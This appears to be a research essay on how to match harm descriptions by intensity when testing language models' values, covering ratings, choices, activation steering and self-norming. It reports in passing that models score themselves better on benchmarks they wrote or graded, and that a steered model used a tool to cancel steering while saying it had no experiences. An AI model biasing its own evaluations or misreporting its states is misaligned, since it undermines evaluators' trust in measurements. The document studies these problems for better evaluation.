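Agreement is lower among words of similar valence, which are the ones a builder has to match. In *The Impact of Context on Affective Norms*, men's and women's valence ratings of 1,034 Spanish words correlated .93 overall but only .61 among the negative words. Most of the drop is explained by the narrower range of the negative words' ratings. Their spread is a little over a third of the whole set's, and for that spread the range formula given earlier predicts a correlation of about .67.

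Women also gave more extreme valence ratings than men in the Spanish study. Women averaged 3.09 for negative words and 6.91 for positive ones, while men averaged 3.51 and 6.29. *Affective Norms for 4900 Polish Words Reload (ANPW_R)* reports the same pattern. This difference affects matching only if the groups disagree about which words are equal. If women's ratings were simply a stretched version of men's, any two words that were equal for men would also be equal for women.

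Mohammad found significant differences by age, gender and personality in how people understand the valence and arousal of words. A test builder should therefore choose raters from the population the conclusion is about, such as the people who will use the model, and check whether any pair is equally intense for one group but not for another.

### How much models differ on individual words

Kriegmair and Wulff measured how far models depart from one another when they rate the same words. They asked ten open-weight models, with 14 billion to 235 billion parameters, to rate about 107,000 words on 14 dimensions. The dimensions included valence, arousal, concreteness, humour and morality, but not intensity in general. Each model rated each word five times on each dimension, which produced 74.9 million usable ratings. The researchers then split every rating into parts:

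rating = overall average + shared view + bias + idiosyncrasy + residual

The shared view is how far the models as a group rate the word above or below the average word. Bias is one model's tendency to rate all words high or low. Idiosyncrasy is a model's stable deviation on a particular word, after removing the shared view and the model's bias. The residual is the remaining variation among the five answers.

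| Part of the rating | Average share of variance | Effect on matching for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared view | 32.1% | affects all models alike |
| Idiosyncrasy | 16.9% | can make a matched pair unequal |
| Bias and residual together | 51.0% | bias cancels out within a pair, and repeated ratings reduce the residual |

The calculation itself doesn't produce the idiosyncrasy. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated data with no idiosyncrasy, 100 times for each dimension, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033 per cent of the variance to it. They also tried to predict each model's deviations on one dimension from deviations on the other 13. The model's own deviations explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as other models' deviations did. A model's deviations are therefore related across dimensions, though this ratio doesn't show how accurate the predictions were.

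If we ignore bias and the residual, two models' ratings would correlate at about 32.1/(32.1 + 16.9), or .66. The figure is rough because it uses averages over very different dimensions. Idiosyncrasy accounted for 4.8 per cent of the variance in valence, 22.6 per cent in arousal, and 34.0 per cent in how masculine or feminine a word seems.

We can use these shares to estimate how unequal a matched pair would be for a particular model. If two words are equal in the part of the ratings that the models share, the typical gap between them for one model is √(2 × idiosyncrasy share), or 0.31 standard deviations of all the ratings for valence and 0.67 for arousal. If the builder accepts gaps of up to 0.25 standard deviations, and a model's deviations from the shared ratings follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the pairs would also be matched for that model on valence and about 29 per cent on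 arousal. If the models' deviations are unrelated to one another, fewer than one pair in 200 would be matched for all ten models, even on valence.

A test builder who wants to match items on model-represented intensity therefore has to match them separately for each tested model. Ratings from another model, such as GPT-4o, can't replace the tested model's own, because each model deviates from human perception in different ways.

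The low figure for valence is encouraging, because the valence question was close to a question about intensity. The models rated each word as "not", "weakly", "moderately" or "strongly" positive, and rated how negative it was in the same way. But with only four possible ratings on each scale, *awful* and *terrible* could easily get the same one. The figure also covers the whole dictionary, in which most of the variation is between good and bad words. Suppose the shared view accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in valence. Among very negative words whose shared ratings spread a quarter as widely, the shared variance would be a sixteenth as large, or 5 per cent of the original total. Idiosyncratic variance, if it stayed at 4.8 per cent of that total, would be about as large.

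In other ways, the figures may exaggerate the problem. If a model uses the ends of the scale more than others do, the formula counts the difference as idiosyncrasy, even though stretching the scale alone leaves matched pairs equal. Misreading a scale would also inflate the figures. The arousal prompt used 1 for excited and 9 for calm, and many of the people who rated words for the 2013 norms appear to have used a similar scale backwards. If any model did the same, some of the 22.6 per cent for arousal reflects that mistake.

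Idiosyncrasy also measures how far a model departs from other models, not from people, so the ten models could agree with each other and still disagree with people. Kriegmair and Wulff take the models' moderate correlations with human norms (.48 to .67) as a sign that models' representations differ partly in kind from people's. They may be right, but coarse rating scales and errors in the human norms also lower these correlations. We can't tell from the correlations alone how much of the disagreement reflects a real difference in meaning.

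Each dimension had only one prompt wording, except valence, which had one for positive and one for negative. A model's stable deviation could therefore come partly from the prompt. Prompts mattered a great deal in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), which varied the model, the prompt template and the response format. Differences between the people rated accounted for only 10.5 per cent of the variance in total scores in one analysis and 13.0 per cent in another. Some of the remaining variance came from differences that raised or lowered everyone's scores, which would be harmless for matching. Rating depression is very different from rating words, but the result is a reason to vary the prompt before treating a deviation as a property of the model.

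The models also rated words in isolation, so the study can't show whether a model that overrates *terrible* also overrates "a terrible lie". Kriegmair and Wulff also didn't test whether a model's idiosyncratic ratings predict its choices. A builder could test both by taking pairs of phrases that people rate equal and checking whether each model tends to prevent the harm whose description it rates as stronger.

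## How can a model's own representation of intensity be measured?

A word's strength can distort a model's choice only if the model encodes that strength and uses it to choose. Researchers can ask the model for a rating, compare the probabilities it gives to phrases, observe its choices as a description gets stronger, or look for intensity in its activations. Only experiments that change the activations and then observe the choices test both whether the model encodes strength and whether it uses it.

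| Evidence | What researchers record | What they can mistake for the model's intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | the number the model prints | its estimate of what people would say |
| Phrase probability | whether "bad but not terrible" is likelier than the reverse | word frequency and habits of phrasing |
| Choices | how often the model picks an outcome as its description gets stronger | how much weight it gives that kind of outcome |
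| Activation direction | how far a phrase lies along a line in the activations | information the model encodes but doesn't use |

### Stated ratings and phrase probabilities

A model that rates "a terrible lie" 6 out of 7 may be estimating what people would say. Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o how an expression "makes a person feel", which is the right question if the ratings are meant to replace human norms. But the model can answer it correctly even if the phrase affects its own choices differently, just as someone with no fear of spiders can predict that others will find the word *spider* frightening.

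A model asked how a word makes "you" feel can repeat, in the first person, the many descriptions of people's reactions to words in its training text, so the question doesn't isolate the model's own representation. Asking the model to explain its ratings doesn't help much either. Conde and colleagues warn that it may give a textbook account of what it should consider, regardless of what happens inside it.

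Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, contrasted a model's answers with its probabilities. A researcher can read the probabilities the model gives to *is* and *are* after "The keys to the cabinet", or can quote that phrase in a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways.

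Hu and Levy compared prompting a model with reading its probabilities directly. They tested six models on tasks that ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to picking the more grammatical of two sentences. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, and the prompted answers matched the probabilities less well as the question moved further from simple word prediction. They conclude only that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They tried only three wordings per task, without examples, on models that are now several generations old.

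Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter test on 21 open models. They asked whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model. They conclude that the models fail this test.

A test builder could run a similar check for intensity. Suppose a model's ratings correlate .6 with the strength that its choices imply, but a closely related model's ratings predict those choices just as well. Then the first model's ratings give no evidence that it has special access to its own intensities, and the .6 correlation probably reflects what both models have learned about the words.

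In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found some introspection in models trained to predict their own behaviour. The models could predict some simple properties of their behaviour, but they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would change their answers. A test builder needs a very similar prediction about whether a stronger adjective will change the model's choice.

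Phrase probabilities avoid the problem of self-report, but they measure word prediction directly and intensity only indirectly. The probabilities of "bad but not terrible" and "terrible but not bad" show only how writers tend to order the two words. The method also works poorly for whole test items. "A bad injury but not a terrible lie" is an odd phrase whichever harm is worse, so its probability is little help in comparing their strength.

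Access to a model's word probabilities is another obstacle. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary words from one of its GPT-3.5 models.

### Inferring intensity from choices

Suppose the tested model must choose between preventing an injury to a stranger and giving $1,000 to a charity. The researcher keeps the sum fixed and describes the injury as "bad" in half the trials and "terrible" in the other half. The model chooses to prevent the injury in 60 per cent of the "bad" trials and 90 per cent of the "terrible" ones.

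The Bradley–Terry model turns these percentages into a scale. It gives each option a value and assumes that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(value of A − value of B)</sup>)

If *p* is the share of trials in which the model chooses A, then

value of A − value of B = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

If we set the value of the $1,000 to zero, preventing the bad injury is worth ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and preventing the terrible one is worth ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. Changing *bad* to *terrible* therefore adds 1.79.

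A Thurstone model also estimates the gap between the injuries from these percentages, but with different assumptions. It treats each option's value as varying around a mean and assumes that the option with the higher value on a given trial is chosen. If the difference in value between the injury and the sum varies equally in both comparisons, the gap is 1.03 standard deviations of that difference. The two models use different units but give the same order.

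The fixed sum makes it possible to measure the gap between the two injuries. If the model had to choose between them directly, it would probably prevent the terrible one every time, which would show which injury it treats as worse, but not by how much. Even with the sum, the estimate of 1.79 is rough, with a margin of error of about 0.77 for 100 independent trials of each description. Repeating an identical prompt adds little if the model always answers the same way, so the researcher should also vary the details of the scenario and the order of the options.

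Choices also mix a word's strength with the weight the model gives to the harm. If *w* is the weight it gives to injuries, the gap is

*w* × (strength of "terrible injury" − strength of "bad injury")

Suppose the gap between *bad* and *terrible*, estimated from a model's choices, is 1.79 for injuries but only 0.90 for lies. The model may encode a smaller difference between the words when they describe lies, or it may give lies less weight. The choices can't distinguish these explanations, because doubling either the difference or the weight would double the gap.

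In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues fitted Thurstone scales to models' choices between described states of the world and found that more capable models made more coherent choices. But wording can still affect coherent choices. If an outcome is always described with the same strong adjective, it can raise the outcome's value in every comparison, and the choices will still fit a single scale.

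Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) varied the stated intensity of pain in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* In one version of their game, the model picks a number from 1 to 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a momentary pain. The researchers described the pain's intensity with a number or with words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". Choosing 2 avoids the pain but gives up one point, so the intensity at which a model switches from 3 to 2 shows where the pain begins to outweigh that point. By changing the number of points at stake, a test builder could measure how many points the model will give up to avoid the pain each word describes.

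Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each had at least one trade-off in which most answers switched once the pain or pleasure passed a certain intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 put avoiding pain ahead of points at every intensity, so their choices don't show whether they distinguish mild pain from intense pain.

The switching point depends on the model's obedience as well as on intensity. The prompt tells the model to maximise points, so avoiding the pain means disobeying an instruction, and two models may switch at different words because one is more obedient. *The Pain Axis* (2026) also criticises existing tasks for often lacking matched controls that involve no emotion. One such control could replace the pain with a flash of light described in the same words, from "extremely mild" to "extremely intense". If the model switched at the same point, it would probably be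 reacting to the degree words and not to the badness of pain.

Results also depend heavily on how researchers ask for the choice. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put the same 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, to eight recent models in five question formats. The formats were a choice between two outcomes, a step-by-step increase in intensity expressed in numbers, a similar increase expressed in words, an exchange rate, and a prediction of the model's own choice. Only 12.4 per cent of the variance between models held across formats, and the rest depended on the format.

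The reliability of a model's ranking of the outcomes across the five formats was only .348. Hung estimates that reaching .80 would take about 38 formats, which matches the Spearman–Brown formula. This small independent project excluded three of the eight models because too few of their answers could be scored, and the outcomes concerned the models' own treatment, not harms to others. Even so, a builder who infers intensity from choices should use the same format as the final test.

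### Finding and changing directions in the activations

A direction is a line through the space of a model's activations, such as the one from the difference-vector method. A phrase's position along this line gives its score. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers can steer the model by adding the direction to its activations while it runs, then observe what changes.

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's activations that represent valence and arousal. Using about 211,000 short texts labelled with 27 emotions or as neutral, they subtracted the average activations for neutral texts from the average for each emotion. They then found the combinations of these differences that best matched the model's own ratings of the 27 emotion words. When they placed 44,728 English words along the two directions, the words'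 positions correlated with human ratings at up to .71 for valence and .23 for arousal.

Steering along the valence direction moved the valence of the model's writing up or down by about three-quarters of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It also raised arousal, by 0.49 points when the steering was towards positive valence and by 0.22 when it was towards negative. Anyone who found an "intensity" direction would therefore have to check that steering along it didn't also change valence or arousal.

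Sun and colleagues also replaced the model's ratings of the emotion words with human ones. The activations matched the human ratings equally well for valence and better for arousal, where the correlation rose from .87 to .95 in one model. If the model's ratings were a special report of its own representation, we would expect them to match its activations better than human ratings do. The result is evidence that they are not, but it is weak because it rests on only 27 emotion words.

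Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, came closer to measuring intensity. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model, the points-and-pain game from Keeling and colleagues. Simple probes recovered the order of the eight pain descriptions from the model's activations, with rank correlations of up to .83. But they fitted and evaluated the probes on the same prompts, so the probes might do worse on new ones.

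The activations contained information about degree, but the model's choices barely varied with it. The model avoided the painful option almost every time, even when the pain was mild. It may have ignored the degree, or even mild pain may have outweighed a single point.

Bianco and Shiller then steered the model along a direction from pain to pleasure. Before steering, its preference between options 2 and 3 corresponded to choosing 2 about 78 per cent of the time. At one layer, the strongest steering raised this to about 90 per cent one way and lowered it to about 42 per cent the other way. Weak steering had almost no effect, and at another layer the effect was reversed. The direction separated pleasure from pain rather than mild pain from severe pain, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses intensity when it chooses.

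Much larger effects are possible. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a scale to Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks, then found a direction in the model's activations that predicted each task's place on the scale. For tasks not used in fitting, the predictions correlated about .87 with the choice-based values. They then added the direction to the activations on one task's text and subtracted it from those on the other's. This moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 1 to 99 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

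This direction influences the model's choices, but it represents preference rather than intensity. Telling the model "you adore cheese" raises the scores of tasks about cheese, though the tasks haven't changed. If a test builder matched a lie and an injury on this direction, the model would have little preference between them, which would remove the difference in values that the test is supposed to find.

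Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated the effect of an internal state from the effect of words. The model first wrote about its visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". It then processed the same text again, and during the passages about one zone, they steered it by adding a direction that ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotional passages. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, so any change in the choice had to come from what the model had stored while reading.

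In five of seven open-weight models, the preference for a zone rose as the steering became more positive and fell as it became more negative. Random directions had much smaller effects, and in those five models, directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow did too. In the three models tested with passages about someone called Maya visiting the zones instead of the model, steering had about the same effect. The model seems to have stored the added valence mainly as a property of the zone, which is how a description of harm would have to work in a test of values.

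These results show that the amount of valence a model encodes can affect its choices even when no word changes. They don't show how large an effect an ordinary adjective has, because the researchers chose the doses, and the difference between *bad* and *terrible* may be far smaller than those doses.

Berg and Kaiser also compared versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive stages of its training. The valence direction was nearly the same in all of them. Its effect on the model's choices was small in the earliest version and grew mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers in which one was preferred. Finding a valence direction in a model therefore doesn't show how much it affects the model's choices.

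None of these studies ran the matching experiment for intensity. It would take the average difference in activations between *bad* and *terrible* across many nouns and add it to the activations for "a bad injury". If the model's choices then matched its choices for "a terrible injury", the direction would meet both conditions.

### When the measures disagree

Models' stated ratings and choices often give different results. In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren and colleagues asked models to rate from 1 to 7 how happy a conversation had made them, and to say which of two conversations had made them happier. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that the two measures had an average correlation of .47 across 42 models, so they shared about a fifth of their variance. The measures agreed more closely in more capable models.

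Even that agreement is hard to interpret, because both measures rely on the model's descriptions of its feelings. Williams argues that such tests don't adequately separate valence from preferences, value judgements or role-play. Role-play matters even to test builders who don't need to know whether a model feels anything, because a model might give harms the ratings expected of a caring assistant, then choose between them on some other basis.

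Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool that cancelled the steering, without telling it what the steering did. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong negative steering and about 7 per cent under random steering. In one reply under negative steering, its words and actions diverged when it used the tool but wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences.

In a test built from choices, the choice results should count most. If a model rates two descriptions as equally strong, but swapping one for the other changes how often it gives up the $1,000, the descriptions aren't matched for that model. If the ratings or activations differ but the choices don't, the builder should first check whether the model picked the same option nearly every time, as Gemma-2-9B-it did. If so, the builder should change the dollar amount. If the choices still don't differ, the difference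 in strength is probably harmless in that format.

The other measures are most useful where choices are ambiguous. In the earlier example, *terrible* added 1.79 to the value of preventing an injury and 0.90 to that of preventing a lie. If an intensity direction already validated by steering shows the same step from *bad* to *terrible* for both harms, the model probably gives less weight to lies. If the step is half as large for lies, the smaller increase in intensity could explain the whole difference.

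No study described here compares all four measures on the intensity of words. Bianco and Shiller come closest, but they compared only activations and choices, in one small model whose choices hardly varied. Researchers could compare all four on any open-weight model by applying them to the same phrases, made by putting half-scales such as *bad*, *awful*, *terrible* in front of a fixed set of nouns.

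## Is it circular to let a model rate the items used to test it?

Letting a model rate its own test items is circular if the ratings contain part of the value that the test is meant to measure. Matching items on those ratings then removes some of that value from the result, even if the ratings were collected in separate prompts. No published study seems to have tested this practice directly, so the size of the loss is unknown.

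People who call self-norming circular can also mean two other problems. A model can make the same mistake when it rates an item and when it chooses in the test, so its ratings and choices seem to confirm each other. Models also rate items differently, so each model can end up with a different test.

### When a model's own ratings do no harm

Using someone's own ratings to prepare a test for them isn't always circular. In the research on moral choice described earlier, the experimenters calibrated the electric shock to the level that each participant had rated 8 out of 10. They could still test how participants weighed shocks against money, because the calibration didn't determine the answer. But they couldn't have used the same shocks to find out who feels shocks more strongly, because they had already made the ratings equal.

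Self-norming is also calibration if the model's rating depends only on the intensity it represents. Let *I* be the model-represented intensity of a description and *R* the model's rating of it. If

*R* = *a* + *sI*

and *s* is positive, two descriptions with equal ratings also have equal intensities, whatever the values of *a* and *s*. As explained earlier, shifting or stretching all the ratings doesn't affect matching.

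### How matching can remove part of a value

The trouble begins when the model's values affect its ratings. Suppose its aversion to an outcome is

aversion = *V* + *bI*

where *V* is the disvalue it gives to that kind of harm, such as lying or injury, and *b* is how much each point of intensity adds. Suppose its rating is

*R* = *I* + *cV*

If *c* is zero, the rating reflects intensity alone. If *c* is positive, the model's ratings of the harms it disvalues more are higher than the intensity it represents them as having.

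Now match an injury with a lie. Write Δ for the injury's figure minus the lie's. Matching makes the two ratings equal, so

Δ*I* + *c*Δ*V* = 0, which means Δ*I* = −*c*Δ*V*

The difference in aversion that the test measures is then

Δ*V* + *b*Δ*I* = Δ*V* − *bc*Δ*V* = (1 − *bc*)Δ*V*

The table works through an example with *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5.

| | Injury | Lie | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disvalue, *V* | 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
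| Rating, *R* | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Represented intensity, *R* − 0.5*V* | 4.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Aversion, *V* + 0.8*I* | 6.6 | 6.0 | 0.6 |

The model is more averse to injuries than to lies, which raises its ratings of injuries. An injury it rates 6 is therefore described more mildly than a lie it rates 6. The milder wording offsets part of the model's preference for preventing injuries, so a true difference of 1.0 is measured as 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, the language model would prevent the injury in 65 per cent of trials instead of 73.

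With *c* at 1.25, the measured difference is zero, so the model appears to have no preference about which harm it prevents. We get this value, which equals 1/*b*, when the rating simply follows the model's aversion to the whole outcome. A prompt such as "How bad is this outcome?" invites that kind of rating. "How strong is the wording of this description?" should be safer, but the model may still rate how bad the outcome is.

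Matching a lie with an injury on the model's choices has the same effect, and so does matching them on the preference direction described earlier. Using choices to compare "a bad injury" with "a terrible injury" is safe because *V* is the same for both.

If *c* is above 1.25 in this example, the measured preference reverses. If *c* is negative, the test exaggerates the preference, and a *c* of −0.5 would turn a true difference of 1.0 into a measured difference of 1.4. Adding items doesn't help in any of these cases, because every matched pair has the same distortion.

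The same problem affects comparisons between models. Suppose two models have identical values, but *c* is 0 for one and 0.5 for the other. Their measured differences are 1.0 and 0.6, so the second model appears to give injuries less weight relative to lies. Further training that changed only how a model rates descriptions would also look like a change in its values.

The derivation assumes that value and intensity add. If they multiply instead, with aversion equal to *V* × *I*<sup>*b*</sup> and the rating equal to *I* × *V*<sup>*c*</sup>, the same steps applied to the logarithms give the same factor of 1 − *bc*.

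### Do human raters have the same problem?

People's values probably affect their ratings too. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) estimated how individual annotators lean when they label texts by moral theme. One annotator leaned towards the care label and away from the harm label, and two others tended to find no moral theme. Annotators who leaned the same way on one theme could lean opposite ways on another. The annotators labelled moral content rather than rating intensity, and some of their leanings may come from how they understood the task. But the result makes it hard to assume that *c* is zero for people.

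We can repeat the derivation with a human panel. To keep it simple, suppose the tested model represents intensity just as people do. The panel's ratings are *I* + *c*<sub>h</sub>*V*<sub>h</sub>, where *V*<sub>h</sub> is the disvalue that the panel gives to the harm. Matching on those ratings makes Δ*I* equal to −*c*<sub>h</sub>Δ*V*<sub>h</sub>, so the test measures

Δ*V* − *bc*<sub>h</sub>Δ*V*<sub>h</sub>

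The error now depends on the panel's values, not the tested model's. Suppose the panel considers injuries one point worse than lies, with *b* = 0.8 and *c*<sub>h</sub> = 0.5. Every model with that *b* then loses 0.4 points, whatever its own values are.

| True difference in the model's values | Measured, items matched on its own ratings | Measured, items matched on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
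| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Human ratings are better for comparing models. If two models' values differ by 1.0, their results also differ by 1.0 when both are tested with human ratings, but by only 0.6 when each is tested with its own ratings, or by some other amount if *c* isn't the same for both.

Human ratings aren't better for every purpose. A model that gives lies and injuries equal weight correctly scores zero on self-normed items, but on human-normed items it appears to give lies more weight. A builder who only wants to know whether a model distinguishes two kinds of harm has some reason to prefer the model's own ratings, as long as *bc* is well below 1.

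The human error is also easier to deal with. The builder can ask the raters about their values, or recruit a panel whose members disagree about which harm is worse, so that Δ*V*<sub>h</sub> averages close to zero. The builder can't get such a panel from one model. But human ratings leave a further error wherever the model represents intensity differently from people, which is the main argument for using the model's own ratings.

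### What would show that a model's values affect its ratings?

A correlation between a model's ratings and its choices wouldn't be enough to measure *c*, because a model that represents lies as unusually intense will rate them higher and also prevent them more often, even if *c* is zero. A researcher has to change *V* while keeping *I* fixed.

The researcher could fix the intensity with a number, for example by asking the model how large a loss of $500 is when a swindler causes it and when a storm causes it. If the model rates the loss to the swindler as larger, its disapproval of dishonesty has probably affected its rating.

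Another way to estimate *c* is to change the model's values and ask for the ratings again. Suppose further training makes the model disvalue lies by 2 points more, and its rating of "a terrible lie" rises by 1 point. If the represented intensity is unchanged, *c* is 0.5. But training might also change the represented intensity, so the researcher should check it separately, for instance with an intensity direction that steering experiments have validated.

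Nobody seems to have run either test on word intensity. The nearest evidence comes from models that label political texts. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three models' labels with the correct ones on tweets about abortion. According to the correct labels, 67.5 per cent of the tweets opposed abortion. With a neutral prompt, Mistral and Qwen labelled 43.9 per cent as opposed, and Zephyr only 27.9 per cent. The models labelled many of the opposing tweets as having no stance. The best combination of model and prompt reached 53.9 per cent.

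This shows that models can systematically play down strong statements on a charged topic, but not that their values are the reason. They may have learned to be cautious about politics or misread the tweets. All three erred in the same direction, so the result doesn't tie one model's errors to its particular values. If models play down the things they most disapprove of, *c* is negative, and self-norming exaggerates differences in values instead of shrinking them.

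Kriegmair and Wulff found that a model's deviations are related across dimensions, including morality. This also suggests that a model's evaluations may spread into its other ratings, but we would expect the same result if the model understood some words differently.

### Errors that the rating and the choice share

Suppose a test item mentions "a sanctioned payment", meaning an approved one, but the tested model reads it as a banned one. The model rates the payment as serious wrongdoing, so the test's builder pairs it with a serious injury. The model misreads the payment the same way during the test, so its choice agrees with its rating even though the item actually compares a serious injury with a routine payment. Human raters would probably catch the mistake immediately.

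Some differences between a model's ratings and people's are harmless if they also affect the model's choices. If a model represents *terrible* as stronger than people do, both its rating and its choice will reflect this, and matching on the rating removes the effect from the choice. The damaging errors are those about what a description refers to, because they change which harms the test compares.

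Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured shared errors in a different kind of test. They had seven models write benchmarks in maths and language understanding, including the answer keys, and then take them. To allow for differences in difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on benchmarks written by people. On average, a model's ratio was 0.103 higher on its own maths benchmark and 0.058 higher on its own language benchmark. A model that was average on the human-written maths benchmark would score about 10 per cent above average on its own.

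Yuan and colleagues then estimated how much each part of the benchmark contributed, by letting the model supply only that part.

| What the model supplied | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The answers had the largest effect. A model that gets a question wrong when it writes the key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test, and the mistake is then scored as correct. OpenAI's o3-mini marked about 12 per cent of the models' answers in the maths benchmarks as wrong. The researchers also used o3-mini in place of human annotators to separate the three effects, so any errors it shares with the tested models could have distorted the estimates.

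A model's intensity ratings are a little like an answer key, because they determine which descriptions count as equal. But a test of values has no correct answers, so an error shared by the ratings and the model's responses makes the conclusion wrong without making the model look better or worse.

### When each model gets a different test

Self-norming gives different models different pairs of items, which makes their results hard to compare. It can also change how severe the items are. Suppose the injuries' ratings range from 1 to 7, and one model rates nearly all of the lies between 5 and 7 while another rates the same lies between 2 and 4. The builder will pair the lies with severe injuries for the first model and with mild ones for the second. The models' results may then differ because the injuries they were tested on differed in severity.

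Research on translation shows that a model's score can depend on which model built the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write test texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the researchers ranked the translations of each text from 1 (best) to 3. They defined self-bias as a model's average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. A self-bias of −0.5 means a model ranked half a place better, on average, on its own benchmark than on the others.

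| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts and scored the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |
| Only wrote the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Only scored the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark when it both wrote and scored the test. When the models only wrote the texts and a separate automatic metric scored the translations, the bias was smaller for all three. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and from scoring compound. But in the last row, the bias from scoring alone was larger for Gemini and GPT-4.1 than the bias from doing both. In that condition, the models scored translations of texts written by people, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

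The researchers couldn't measure each model's quality directly, so they estimated it from the other two models' benchmarks. If those benchmarks underrate a model, it will look self-biased even if its own benchmark is accurate.

Part of the advantage a model gets from writing the texts seems to come from its weak command of these languages. Each model used its own repetitive patterns, which it could then translate more easily than the other models could. Gemini repeated the same phrases many times in 22.3 per cent of its texts in Aymara and Bemba. Keeping only the 50 texts out of 200 that least resembled the model's other texts reduced the bias from writing for all three models.

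The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English, the case more relevant to most tests of values. For translations from English into Bemba or Aymara, it stayed between −0.15 and 0.15. In a similar experiment with English chatbot prompts, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, but −0.21 for GPT-4.1.

A model that rates words for matching has less influence on a test than one that writes or scores it, because the builder writes the descriptions and the model doesn't judge its own work. The likely error also goes in the opposite direction, since self-bias in benchmarks raises a model's score, while self-norming with a positive *c* makes its values look weaker than they are. Benchmark studies show that a model's habits can distort a test it helps to build, but they can't be used to estimate *c*.

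A direct study would match the same pool of descriptions once on the tested model's ratings and once on human ratings, then compare the results. It would also need to measure *c*, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether the results differed because the model's values affected its ratings or because it represents intensity differently from people.

### Do separate prompts and held-out items solve the problem?

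A defender of self-norming can accept that a model shouldn't rate and choose in the same conversation, because it may adjust its choice to fit the rating it has just given. The builder can avoid this by collecting ratings and choices in separate prompts. The builder can also work out how to match descriptions using one set of items and run the test on a separate, held-out set.

Neuroscience provides a precedent for these precautions. A brain scan measures activity in up to 100,000 small volumes, called voxels, and researchers often select the interesting ones for closer analysis. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) warned against "double dipping", or using the same data to select the voxels and to analyse them. They found it at least once in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Another 20 papers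 gave too little information to judge.

In one simulation, they created a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, then used the same data to compare A with B. There was no true difference between A and B, but the test found a significant difference in 20 of 100 runs, when chance alone would produce about 5. Voxels were more likely to be selected if random noise had raised their signal in A, so A looked stronger than B.

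The distortion can be much larger. In another analysis, researchers seemed able to tell from brain activity which of two tasks a person was doing, with over 90 per cent accuracy. They ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they selected the voxels using independent data, the accuracy for the real scans fell to chance.

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example similar to the selection effect described earlier for matched items. After a treatment with no overall effect, researchers group neurons by their earlier activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. This can happen because some of them were quiet only by chance in the first measurement.

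A test builder would be double dipping if they used the same choices both to match the items and to measure the model's values. Suppose a model would prevent the injury in 70 per cent of trials on every pair in a pool. The builder runs each pair ten times and keeps those that split five to five, which about one pair in ten will do by chance. If the builder reports those same trials, the model seems to have no preference. In new trials on the same pairs, the model would again prevent the injury 70 per cent of the time.

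To avoid double dipping, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend selecting with one set of data and analysing another. They say both sets can come from the same person, as long as the random noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. By this standard, a model can rate the items and then take the test, provided the builder collects ratings and choices separately. So the defender is right that self-norming needn't involve double dipping.

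But the model's values affect its ratings systematically. A model that rates injuries too high because it disvalues them will do so in every prompt. New trials then give a more precise estimate of (1 − *bc*)Δ*V*, when the builder wants Δ*V*. Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that their remedy works for brain scans because real effects recur in new data and noise doesn't. Here the error recurs too. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* likewise distinguishes two kinds of circularity, one involving analyses of noise and the other existing knowledge.

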